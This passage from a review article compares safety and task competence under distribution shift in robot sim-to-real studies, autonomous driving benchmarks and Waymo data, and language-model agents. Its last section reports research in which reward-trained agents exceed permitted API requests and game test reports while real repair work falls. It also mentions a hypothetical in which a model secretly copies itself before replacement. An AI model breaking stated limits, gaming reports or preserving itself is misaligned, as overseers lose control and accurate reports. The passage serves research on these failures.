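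On a simulated cart that swings up a pole, $v$ was highest with the pole nearly upright, where it is least stable, and usually increased with the force of the action. On a simulated four-legged robot, $v$ rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over. The simulators' predictions therefore differed most near failure, which fits the earlier argument that dynamics models are least reliable near unsafe states.

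Disagreement among simulators is still only indirect evidence of how far they are from reality. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_{\xi}D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^*)\le C_1v+C_2\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n,$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real dynamics, or any one simulator, may be from the average simulator. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but not $C_2\varepsilon$. If every simulator leaves out the way tires slide, they can all agree and be wrong, like the ensemble that Cao and Bansal tested. On their conference poster, As and colleagues call disagreement "a good heuristic", which seems a fair description.

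### A race car and a quadruped

The remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. It earned reward for getting closer and for staying near the goal, with small deductions for effort and jerky control. Touching an obstacle incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so a crash counted for more than a light bump.

The quadruped, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn at given speeds. It incurred a cost of 1 for each time step in which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range. Excessive joint movement can make the legs collide, which can cause a fall or damage the hardware. One reason As and colleagues based the cost on joint angles is that the robot measures them accurately.

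As and colleagues trained every policy only in simulation, then tested each one five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. They repeated the training with five random seeds, so their averages cover several policies per method.

| Robot | Training method | Task on hardware | Safety on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race car | Domain randomization | Often overshot the goal | Far over the limit |
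| Race car | SPiDR | Better return | Within the limit |
| Go1 | Domain randomization | Return fell about as much as SPiDR's | Far over the limit |
| Go1 | SPiDR | Completed every trial | Within the limit |
| Go1 | RAMU | Followed commands in 12% of trials | Fell in the rest |

Domain randomization met the limit in simulation on both robots. On the Go1, its drop in return was no larger than SPiDR's, so if SPiDR's drop is acceptable, only safety failed. When As and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm with PPO, domain randomization again met the limit only in simulation, so the result doesn't depend on one algorithm.

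SPiDR's policies drove the car more slowly, which kept the safety cost down and prevented overshooting. This caution improved task performance, although caution usually reduces reward somewhat.

RAMU, Queeney and Benosman's method, failed at both the task and safety because the robot usually fell. A 12% success rate would be six successes in 50 trials if five policies had ten trials each. RAMU had done about as well as SPiDR on several simulated robots with changed bodies, so those tests predicted its performance on the Go1 poorly. As et al. used RAMU's default settings and trained it in a single simulator. They suspect that the lack of domain randomization caused the falls, and suggest combining RAMU with domain randomization.

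The comparison also gave SPiDR an advantage. To set $\eta$, As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real robot and reducing it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first deployment can be safe without any real data, but the final, better-performing policy depends on hardware tests. Choosing the least cautious policy that passes a few trials also tends to select one whose measured cost was low by chance, as Smith and Winkler's argument implies.

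A simpler precaution is to train with a stricter limit. As and colleagues tried limits of 7.5 and 0 for the car. Both lowered the real cost, but not enough to meet the actual limit. With a training limit of 0, the algorithm failed to find a policy that met that limit even in simulation, so this result doesn't reliably show how much safety margin the car needed. A stricter limit also applies the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR concentrates it where the simulators' predictions differ.

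### Tests between simulators

As and colleagues also tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks: a robot reaching a goal among hazards, a cart with a pole, the race car, and three walking or running robots. Most tests varied a physical parameter that had been fixed in training, such as the pole's length. For the car, they trained agents with a model that ignored the forces between tires and ground, then added those forces for the test.

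Agents trained in one simulator and agents trained with plain domain randomization both broke the safety limit on all six tasks, while SPiDR met it on all six. On the car task, SPiDR was the only method that met the limit. Widening the range of throttle settings in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make domain randomization safe on that task.

The direction of the shift may explain some of the violations. In the goal-reaching task, the test robots had as little as 60% of the training robot's damping, motors that were never weaker than normal, and bodies that were at most 5% heavier. Such changes tend to raise return and cost together, as in the earlier examples with stronger motors.

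*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) reports further simulated tests of SPiDR, on the goal-reaching task and on a driving task in which a car follows a human driver. Han and Feng trained agents in 2,048 environments and tested them in 64 new ones. Their own method estimates the new environment's properties from experience and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves.

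| Agent | Goal task, reward | Goal task, cost (limit 10) | Driving, reward | Driving, cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in normal conditions only | 93 → 91 | 9.70 → 29.62 | 478 → 284 | 19.27 → 30.98 |
| Domain randomization | 61 → 83 | 9.63 → 35.92 | 455 → 405 | 15.38 → 21.58 |
| SPiDR | 35 → 43 | 9.95 → 11.20 | 441 → 280 | 15.55 → 18.53 |
| Adversarial training | 30 → 13 | 9.76 → 24.07 | 435 → 366 | 21.03 → 27.80 |
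| Han and Feng's method | 35 → 50 | 9.46 → 8.86 | 434 → 365 | 14.00 → 16.80 |

In the top row, an ordinary agent started out competent and just under its cost limit. In the new goal-reaching environments, it kept 98% of its reward while its cost tripled, so only safety failed. The simulation studies discussed earlier did not include such a case. The reward of the agent trained with domain randomization rose while its cost nearly quadrupled.

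In the driving task, the same kind of ordinary agent lost 40% of its reward and exceeded the cost limit by half, so it failed at both the task and safety. SPiDR lost 37% of its reward but stayed within the limit, so it failed only at the task if the reward floor was anywhere near the training reward. Driving rewards varied widely, with a reported spread of 276 around the ordinary agent's average of 284, so the exact ranking by reward means little.

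Han and Feng found that SPiDR slightly exceeded its limit on the goal-reaching task, where As and colleagues had found it safe. The excess of 1.20 was smaller than the reported spread of 1.65, and Han and Feng used a different learning algorithm than As and colleagues did. In Han and Feng's tests, SPiDR also sometimes stopped the robot completely. Tangri and Calliess found SPiDR safe on their three tasks, but it earned less reward than Dejavu.

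### Other robots

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* found the opposite order to the Go1 trials.

This 2026 paper reports 500 trials of a wheeled Clearpath Jackal in a laboratory with the same layout as its simulator. The robot's success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in the laboratory, while its safety rate went from 99.1% to 99.2%. If both rates are percentages of trials, 50 laboratory trials failed at the task and four were unsafe, so at least 46 of the failed trials were safe.

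The drop in success is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that safety held is weaker, because with only four unsafe trials the true unsafe rate could still be about 1.8%, twice the simulated rate. The policy was also unusually cautious, because its training limited the worst outcomes rather than the average. The trials therefore show that a policy can stay safe on hardware even when its task performance falls, but not that an ordinary constrained agent would do so.

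Robots can also keep learning after they leave the simulator, and what they learn from at that stage affects whether safety or task competence fails. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a KUKA robot arm to reach four targets without rotating its joints too far. The policy met its average cost limit in randomized simulation, but on the real arm it reached the joint limits for some targets.

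Josifovski and colleagues then trained the arm on one target at a time. When it learned from reward alone, its reward rose slightly, but it sped up, overshot the target and hit the joint limits. When it learned from both reward and cost, it slowed down near the target or kept away from it, which reduced cost but limited the gain in reward.

The reward function may have contributed to the first result. At every step, the arm loses reward equal to its distance from the target, and reaching a joint limit ends the episode. If the arm would otherwise have stayed half a meter away for 60 more steps, hitting a joint limit avoids a loss of 30 units of reward, which are counted as cost instead. An agent that ignores cost can therefore gain from a violation, so its higher reward doesn't necessarily mean it became better at reaching.

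In a harder task, the same arm had to position its gripper around a small box. Without further practice, the policy grasped the box in 20% of attempts, both on hardware and in a simulation tuned to resemble it. After practice that included cost, it succeeded in 60% of attempts on hardware, with an average cost of zero. All the success rates are multiples of 20%, which would fit one attempt by each of the five trained policies. If so, successes rose from one to three.

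Other studies measure only safety or only task competence on hardware. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports that a learned walking policy exceeded the robot's limits 10.04 times per second on hardware, mostly by demanding too much torque, compared with 3.14 torque violations per second in simulation. A filter that corrects each command removed all violations in simulation and left only some joint-speed violations on hardware. The researchers used only simulation to test whether the filter interfered with walking, because hardware tests were too risky and would have needed too many trials.

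*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) reports task success but not safety. Several methods with high success in simulation transferred poorly to hardware. But success was often higher on the real robot than in simulation, because the simulator varied conditions so widely. Real-world conditions can therefore be easier than simulated ones, at least for the task.

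### Few trials under supervision

A violation on hardware is strong evidence that a policy can be unsafe, but a few trials without one are only weak evidence of safety. The calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate of 45% after five trials without a violation, 26% after ten, and almost 6% after 50. The trials also weren't fully independent, because the race car always started from roughly the same place and each Go1 policy received the same sequences of commands. This made the comparison between methods fairer, but the trials covered fewer situations.

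The safety results also depend on the chosen threshold. The Go1 incurred a safety cost once a joint passed 75% of its limit, well before mechanical damage was certain. With a threshold of 90%, the same movements would have incurred less cost, and domain randomization might have passed. A record of how far and how often each joint moved would let readers apply their own threshold. Falls need a separate count, because a fallen robot that lies still with its joints in the middle of their range incurs no cost under this rule and could count as failing only at the task.

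Supervision can also change whether safety or task competence appears to fail first. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot that transfers a body from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulator held the wheelchair in place, so some policies learned to push hard against it, which would have tipped the real chair. The researchers enlarged the chair's simulated outline to remove this behavior before the hardware trials. The real robot also stops when a commanded torque or a joint error exceeds its rated limit. Such a stop can turn a dangerous movement into an unfinished transfer, so the results might show a task failure where an unprotected robot would have caused harm.

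Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, noted that a robot trained in an isolated area may behave dangerously around people, because the area doesn't resemble the place where it will work. Their alternative was to limit the robot's strength until it had shown that it was safe. If $p_u$ is the probability of an unsafe event, and the greatest possible damage is proportional to the torque limit $T$, then in suitable units the expected damage stays below $D$ as long as

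$$p_uT\le D.$$

Their algorithm estimates how much the probability $p_u$ could rise after the next update and sets the torque limit $T$ accordingly. If the estimated probability doubles, the torque limit halves. The robot then works more slowly or can't lift its load, so if the estimate of $p_u$ is good, unfamiliar conditions reduce task performance before they increase expected damage.

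## Rare driving situations as evidence

Driving separates task competence from safety better than most robot tasks do, because researchers can measure progress along a route and collisions separately. Most miles are routine, and most harm occurs in a few unusual situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, far more than any robot in a laboratory. The main drawback of driving as evidence is that few driving systems are constrained agents in the CMDP sense. Many imitate human drivers, and others follow handwritten rules.

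A long-tail scenario is a situation so rare that ordinary driving data contain few or no examples of it. Testing a system only on such scenarios is a distribution shift, even if each could have occurred in training, because the mix of scenes differs from the mix in training.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safe driving is hard to learn because dangerous moments are rare. Training improves a neural network by estimating a gradient, which indicates how to change the network's parameters. Each scene in the data gives one noisy estimate, and training averages them. Liu and Feng assume that only a small share $\rho$ of scenes is critical for safety and that the others contribute nothing to the gradient on average, though they still add noise.

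Let $\sigma_{\text{all}}^2$ be the variance of one scene's contribution when every scene counts, and $\sigma_{\text{crit}}^2$ the variance when training sets the contributions of ordinary scenes to zero. If the contributions from critical and ordinary scenes are equally large on average (in mean square), then

$$\sigma_{\text{all}}^2\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_{\text{crit}}^2}{\rho}.$$

If one scene in a million is critical, the gradient estimate has at least a million times as much variance when training uses all scenes as when it uses only the critical ones. Training on all scenes therefore takes about a million times as many scenes to estimate the gradient equally well.

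By the same reasoning, the task should be much easier to learn. Nearly every scene contains some information about staying in lane and moving along the route, so $\rho$ is close to 1 for progress. A car could therefore learn to drive competently long before it learned to handle emergencies. But some parts of the task are rare too. Ordinary data contain as few examples of steering around the wreckage of a crash as of near misses, so the argument predicts that both task competence and safety will suffer in long-tail scenarios.

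Liu and Feng say that the assumption of equally large contributions fits best at the start of training, because the network is still random. Once the network drives well in ordinary scenes, those scenes probably add less noise, and the penalty for rarity shrinks.

Training only on the critical scenes could help, but someone has to identify them first. Liu and Feng point out that the network needs near misses as well as crashes. Predicting danger poses a similar problem, because overestimating the chance that another driver will make a reckless move makes a system too cautious, while underestimating it can cause a crash.

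Rarity also makes testing slow. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to rule out a worse rate. Simulation can reduce the driving needed. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines a continuous measure of safety and estimates the probability that it drops below a threshold in standard traffic. The estimate is only as accurate as the model of standard traffic. The paper uses this measure instead of checking whether the car behaves correctly because correct behavior can be hard to define. In its example, a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as an error.

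### Penalties for collisions in difficult scenes

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, tested an early remedy. They compared four ways of training a driving policy, using more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. BC copies the human's action in each situation, and MGAIL imitates human driving while acting in simulation. SAC learns by trial and error from penalties alone, which apply when the car comes within a meter of another vehicle or the road's edge. BC-SAC, their own method, combines those penalties with imitation.

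To find difficult scenes, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash in a segment. The table shows results for policies trained on the ordinary mix of scenes. A policy fails if it collides or leaves the road, and progress is the distance it covers relative to the human driver.

| Method | Failures, all scenes | Failures, hardest 1% | Progress, all scenes |
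|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 4.4% | 9.7% | 99% |
| MGAIL | 2.5% | 7.3% | 100% |
| SAC | 6.7% | 5.3% | 78% |
| BC-SAC | 3.4% | 3.7% | 95% |

The imitators' failure rates doubled or tripled in the hardest scenes, while BC-SAC's hardly changed. An explicit penalty for danger therefore made safety much more even across easy and hard scenes, but somewhat reduced progress. Training on the hardest tenth of scenes also helped, as one would expect from Liu and Feng's argument. It lowered the failure rate in the hardest 1% of scenes to 5.8% for BC and 2.6% for BC-SAC, although BC-SAC's progress over all scenes fell to 88%. Training on the hardest 1% alone was worse for every method except SAC.

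The rise in the imitators' failures is weak evidence that safety fails before task competence does. Lu and colleagues selected the hard scenes for their risk of collision, which partly explains why collisions rise there. They also report progress only for the full set of scenes, so BC's progress may also have dropped in the hardest ones.

The simulator also made cautious policies look less safe. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, so a policy's car might get hit from behind if it slowed down more than the human driver had. Lu and colleagues examined 40 BC-SAC failures and found that 15 were collisions in which a replayed car hit the policy's car because the policy's car was no longer where the human driver had been. For MGAIL, it was 6 of 40.

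### The same planners in two long-tail benchmarks

Later benchmarks report progress and collisions separately within the rare scenes. Several build on nuPlan, a simulator that starts from recorded traffic. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scores 92 out of 100 on Val14, nuPlan's usual test of 1,118 ordinary scenes. It tries several speeds and small offsets from the center of its lane and picks the best. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) searched Val14 for scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. They found only 51, and 28 of those came from simulator faults or unrealistic behavior by other cars. Ten involved collisions with pedestrians or during merges.

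Hallgarten and colleagues built a benchmark, interPlan, by adding obstacles, pedestrians and new goals to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten each of eight types, including construction zones, crash sites, jaywalkers and lane changes in light to dense traffic. No planner was trained on these scenarios. PDM-Closed scored highest of the eight existing planners, with only 42. A planner scores zero on a scenario if the car causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the planner failed at safety or at the task.

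The 30 lane-change scenarios do have separate results. PDM-Closed had no collisions in them but never reached the goal lane. It was designed without the ability to change lanes, so it lacked the skill rather than failing to generalize it. The learned planners attempted more lane changes than PDM-Closed and collided more often. All eight planners missed the goal lane more often than they collided, by 3 to 100 percentage points.

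Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, got very different results with some of the same planners. Their benchmark, SemanticPlan, adds people and vehicles to more than 230 scenarios, and a language model controls them according to written roles. The people might get out of a car or walk into the road to pick something up. In the collision-prone scenarios, the researchers score progress and safety separately, each from 0 to 1. The table lists the four planners that both studies tested. IDM is a simple rule for following a lane at a safe distance, and the last two learned from recorded driving.

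| Planner | Ordinary scenes (Val14) | interPlan, all types | Lane changes: reached goal lane | Lane changes: no collision | SemanticPlan: progress | SemanticPlan: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 | 0% | 100% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| IDM | 77 | 31 | 0% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| UrbanDriver | 50 | 4 | 30% | 47% | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| GC-PGP | 55 | 10 | 17% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.43 |

IDM appears perfectly safe but fails the task in the lane changes, while in SemanticPlan it makes progress but drives dangerously. The difference is probably due to where the hazards are. A car that stays in its lane never faces the danger of merging, so it fails only at the task. In SemanticPlan, the car encounters hazards while driving as usual, which is also enough to make progress. The results are weak evidence of how IDM generalizes because they depend more on what the designers added to the scenes.

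Neither study reports the same separate safety and task scores for ordinary scenes, so they can't show how much each declined in rare ones. The people in SemanticPlan's collision-prone scenarios also follow paths generated in advance, so they can't move out of the way.

More data or better predictions don't obviously fix the problem. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave PDM-Closed perfect knowledge of where other road users would go, and its interPlan score rose only from about 43 to 47. *SAH-Drive* (2025) reports that the planner STR2 reached the best results on Val14 through more data and a larger network but did only slightly better than PDM-Closed on interPlan. The paper attributes the small improvement to the lack of long-tail scenarios in nuPlan's data, as the curse of rarity would suggest.

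Newer systems that reason in words before they act may do somewhat better. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports higher scores for these systems on recorded scenes of rare situations, although one of the three scored lower than two ordinary models. Most average scores still corresponded to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

### Paired routes

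*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It includes 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and goal, and differ in only one feature. For example, an animal might cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or vehicles might be parked at an unusual angle.

Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms on the changed routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues also extended a rule-based program with access to the simulator's true state so that it could handle the new scenes. It succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so the changed routes were passable and most of the learned models' decline was avoidable.

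The study leaves out route completion because cars can nearly always finish such short routes. The lost successes therefore probably came mostly from collisions and other infractions. If so, safety failed while the cars kept moving. CARLA's usual driving score combines route completion with a penalty for infractions, and *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) reports the two parts separately. Doing the same for the paired routes would show whether infractions caused most of the lost successes.

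The models failed worst when they should have stopped. When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, the models often drove into them. One model, PlanT 2.0, received the exact position of every object and still had the largest drop. Another, TransFuser++, detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to continue at full speed. The models had apparently learned to stay in lane and avoid familiar obstacles in familiar ways, but not a general rule against driving into occupied space.

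These routes are short and easy to complete, so they favor failures of safety over failures at the task. InterPlan's lane changes do the opposite. Designers also select scenes that help them compare planners. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), for example, describes 80 rare scenarios that are hard but recoverable and that still separate one planner from another. As with the tests of simulated robots, the share of failures in such a benchmark doesn't show how often cars fail on real roads.

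### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Fleets on public roads meet rare situations at their natural frequency. Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using public crash reports and counting crashes regardless of fault.

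| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's percentages imply (roughly three, 183 and 80), with the human rates treated as exact. They account only for random variation, not for errors in the comparison. For example, many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police, and Waymo adjusts for this only in the any-injury comparison.

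The human rate of injury crashes varies from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's varies only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. If safety broke down whenever the surroundings changed, we would expect Waymo's rate to be much higher in at least one of the five cities.

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims were also lower. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall,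 and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that self-driving cars were significantly less safe than human drivers, but Waymo's record is good evidence that a company can overcome the curse of rarity well enough to reduce injuries. The curse still applies to deaths, since Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

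Crash rates can't show whether safety or task competence generalizes better. They compare a car with human drivers rather than with the same car in training, and they don't measure task performance, such as how many trips the cars failed to complete. The data also come from a successful company, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that crash-rate studies depend on operators that publish their mileage.

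### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its signals on. From the start of the 2025–26 school year, the Austin school district recorded Waymo taxis driving past such buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after a Waymo taxi in Georgia didn't stop properly for a school bus, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On December 10, Waymo notified the agency that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

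Waymo had updated all the recalled taxis by November 17, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Axios reported that Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service in the school districts. But the district counted five violations in November and another on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The car in the December case must have had the update, though some of those in the November cases may not have. By late January, the total was 23, Education Week (2026) reported, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had opened its own investigation.

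NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from the morning of January 12, when an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers passed the same bus. In March 2026, NTSB was still investigating the cause and called its account preliminary.

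If we count an illegal pass as a violation, only safety failed in this case, because the car resumed its trip but broke a rule that protects children. Crash statistics don't include the violation because the car didn't hit anything. That omission matters in Austin, where Waymo's figures imply about 11 injury crashes in all its driving through June 2026, fewer than half the 23 school bus violations the district had documented by January.

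Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo, as it announced the recall, saying it was proud of having twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. The safety record and the recall are compatible. Low crash rates in five places are strong evidence against the view that the system is generally brittle. The bus violations are evidence of a local weakness, in which a system that is safe overall repeatedly breaks one specific rule. The low overall crash rate does not show that the system is safe for a child crossing in front of a school bus.

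It is unclear how bad the weakness was, because the reports don't include how often Waymo's cars met stopped buses and obeyed the law. Without that number, and the same number for human drivers, we can't tell whether 23 violations represent a high rate or a low one.

### Remote help, familiar streets and new software

The January incident also shows why a fleet's record is hard to interpret as evidence about a learned policy. The car stopped without help, and the violation came after a human gave it a wrong answer. On other days, a human's correct answer may have prevented a crash that the software alone would have caused. Both the low crash rate and the bus violations therefore result from software and people working together.

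Waymo also chooses where its cars drive. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways and covers only cities with little or no snow. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which makes the comparison fairer. But the adjustment can't show what would happen on an unmapped road in a blizzard, a much larger distribution shift than a move from Phoenix to Austin.

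The software also changes, whereas the simulation experiments in earlier sections froze the policy before testing it. Waymo's crash rates pool many releases, so a problem in one of them may not show up in the average. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the recall covers software from the August 20, 2025 release until just before the November 5 release. A new release may therefore have introduced the error on streets that hadn't changed. But the school year also began in August, so the cars may have started to meet many more buses.

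Handwritten rules are another confound. PDM Hybrid, the planner with the best safety score in SemanticPlan, combines learning with rules, and Lu and colleagues mention earlier systems that add a rule-based layer to a learned planner to guarantee safety. If a commercial car has such a layer, its safety may hold up in unfamiliar scenes because an engineer wrote a rule that applies everywhere, even if the learned part generalizes poorly. But a rule helps only when the car recognizes that it applies. The car in Austin evidently had some rule about school buses, since it stopped and asked about one, but it got the facts wrong and drove on.

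### Stopping when unsure

A car that stops whenever it is unsure gives up progress for safety, like the overcautious agents in simulation. Gu and colleagues measured this trade-off in scenarios with special constraints, such as areas the car should keep out of. They added a language model to IDM and then let it order the car to stop. The penalty for breaking constraints fell from 0.56 to 0.15, but progress also fell, from 0.60 to 0.40. In a separate set of scenes, where the car sometimes had to honk to get through, progress fell from 0.56 to 0.34.

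When dangerous moments are rare, it is hard for a car to stop only when necessary. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of dangerous moments and gives a false alarm in just 0.1% of harmless ones. If one moment in a million is dangerous, a car that stops at every alarm will stop needlessly about 1,000 times for every justified stop. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, write that existing predictors tend either to be too conservative or to overlook dangerous events. They address this by training in stages on data in which dangerous events become progressively more common.

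Stopping on a road isn't always safe either, because a car that halts in traffic, unlike a delivery robot on a sidewalk, can be hit from behind. Waymo's data include such crashes but don't show how many there were. Rear-end collisions had the smallest statistically significant drop in injuries of any crash type, at 48%. There were 88 of them, almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Unexpected stops may partly explain this, but people also drive into the back of cars that stop for good reasons.

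Waymo's public figures don't include how often its cars stop and strand passengers or block streets, so we can't tell how much of the fleet's safety in unusual situations depends on abandoning the task. In unfamiliar situations, a fleet that stopped half the time could have an excellent crash rate and still be a poor taxi service.

The fallback also depends on the car detecting that something is wrong. In one of Gerstenecker and colleagues' tests, a wall with a life-size picture of a road on it blocked the street. The four best models all scored nearly perfectly on the familiar version of the test and zero on this one. One of them adjusted its planned path to follow the road in the picture, so an instruction to stop when unsure would probably not have helped.

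## Language-model agents

Engineers wrote the limits for the robots and cars discussed so far as cost functions, penalties or rules, but a language-model agent usually gets its limits in ordinary language. The agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, through a program called a scaffold, which passes information to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. Its restraint comes from feedback during training, the instructions for the job, or both.

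The parts of the CMDP have rough equivalents for language-model agents. The reward is a score for the finished work, such as the share of tests that a repaired program passes. The agent incurs a cost when it does something it isn't permitted to do, although developers seldom have a function that recognizes every such action. The shift can be an unfamiliar task, a different wording, new tools, or permissions that change partway through the job. If the instructions state the rule for each new task, the agent doesn't have to infer it from demonstrations, as the students in Slutzky and colleagues' work did, but it still has to find actions that obey it.

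Moving from conversation to action may itself be a distribution shift. Developers often test restraint with short questions about hypothetical situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers may not predict what an agent built on the same model would do, though they say the empirical question is still open. In their example, a questionnaire directly asks a model whether it would secretly copy itself before its developers replace it. An agent in that position would have to infer the situation from messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and would have many more actions to choose from. The same change could also make the agent worse at its job, so their argument gives no reason to expect restraint to fail before competence.

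### Rules that are profitable to break

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, gave language-model agents an explicit cost by building work tasks whose software records every breach of the rules. In the API task, an agent completes computing jobs either locally or by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions allow a total of $A$ requests, but the software accepts more. If the agent has already sent $u$ requests and sends $q$ more, it breaks the rule when

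$$u+q>A.$$

Extra requests produce more real output, so the reward measures useful work accurately. It just doesn't measure whether the agent had permission.

Shen keeps a task only if an agent can reach the basic goal within the rules and if

$$V_c^*<V_s^*,$$

where $V_c^*$ is the highest reward available within the rules and $V_s^*$ the highest available by breaking one. Obeying therefore always costs some reward, as it does when a constraint is binding.

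Starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, Shen trained two kinds of agent by trial and error. The reward-only agent earned the task reward $R$. The penalized agent earned

$$R-\lambda I,\qquad \lambda=1,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the agent broke any rule at any point and 0 otherwise. The best strategy then obeys the rules exactly when $\lambda>V_s^*-V_c^*$. Unlike the price in Lagrangian training, $\lambda$ stays fixed, and one request too many incurs the same penalty as fifty. Both agents received the rules in their instructions.

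Shen ran each task with a low allowance and a high one, which reveals whether an agent obeys merely by doing less. These are the results on the API task, with 48 attempts behind each figure:

| Measure | Original model | Reward-only agent | Penalized agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation, low allowance | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| Attempts with a profitable violation, low allowance | 13% | 71% | 0% |
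| Work done, low allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, high allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

A violation is profitable if it earns more than any rule-abiding strategy could. The penalized agent broke fewer rules than the original model and completed more work. It also used extra permission when it had it. In one pair of runs, it sent 9 requests under the low allowance and 17 under the high one, and its work rose from 0.708 to 1.000.

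The reward-only agent became more competent and less safe at the same time. Its training rewarded violations, so this isn't a failure to generalize, but it shows that a written limit may have little effect when breaking it is rewarded. Even when violations were profitable in only a quarter of the training tasks, a reward-only agent violated the limit in 47 of 48 API attempts after 128 training updates. It performed perfectly under the high allowance, so a test of competence alone would have missed the violations.

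In another task, Validation, the agent repairs software and publishes test reports, and the reward depends on the reports. Reward-only training brought the reported score close to its maximum and led to a violation in every attempt. Actual repair work fell from 0.93 to 0.21, even when the agent had wider permission. Judged by the reward, only safety failed, but the agent also failed at the repairs.

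A penalty introduced late helped much less. Shen continued training an agent that had already learned to break the rules. The agent broke a rule in 44 of 48 API attempts when this training used reward alone, and in 34 when it included the penalty.

### Where the restraint carried over

The penalized agent had trained on the API task and on Allocation, in which an agent distributes resources over several periods without exceeding a fixed total. Shen then tested it on several kinds of change.

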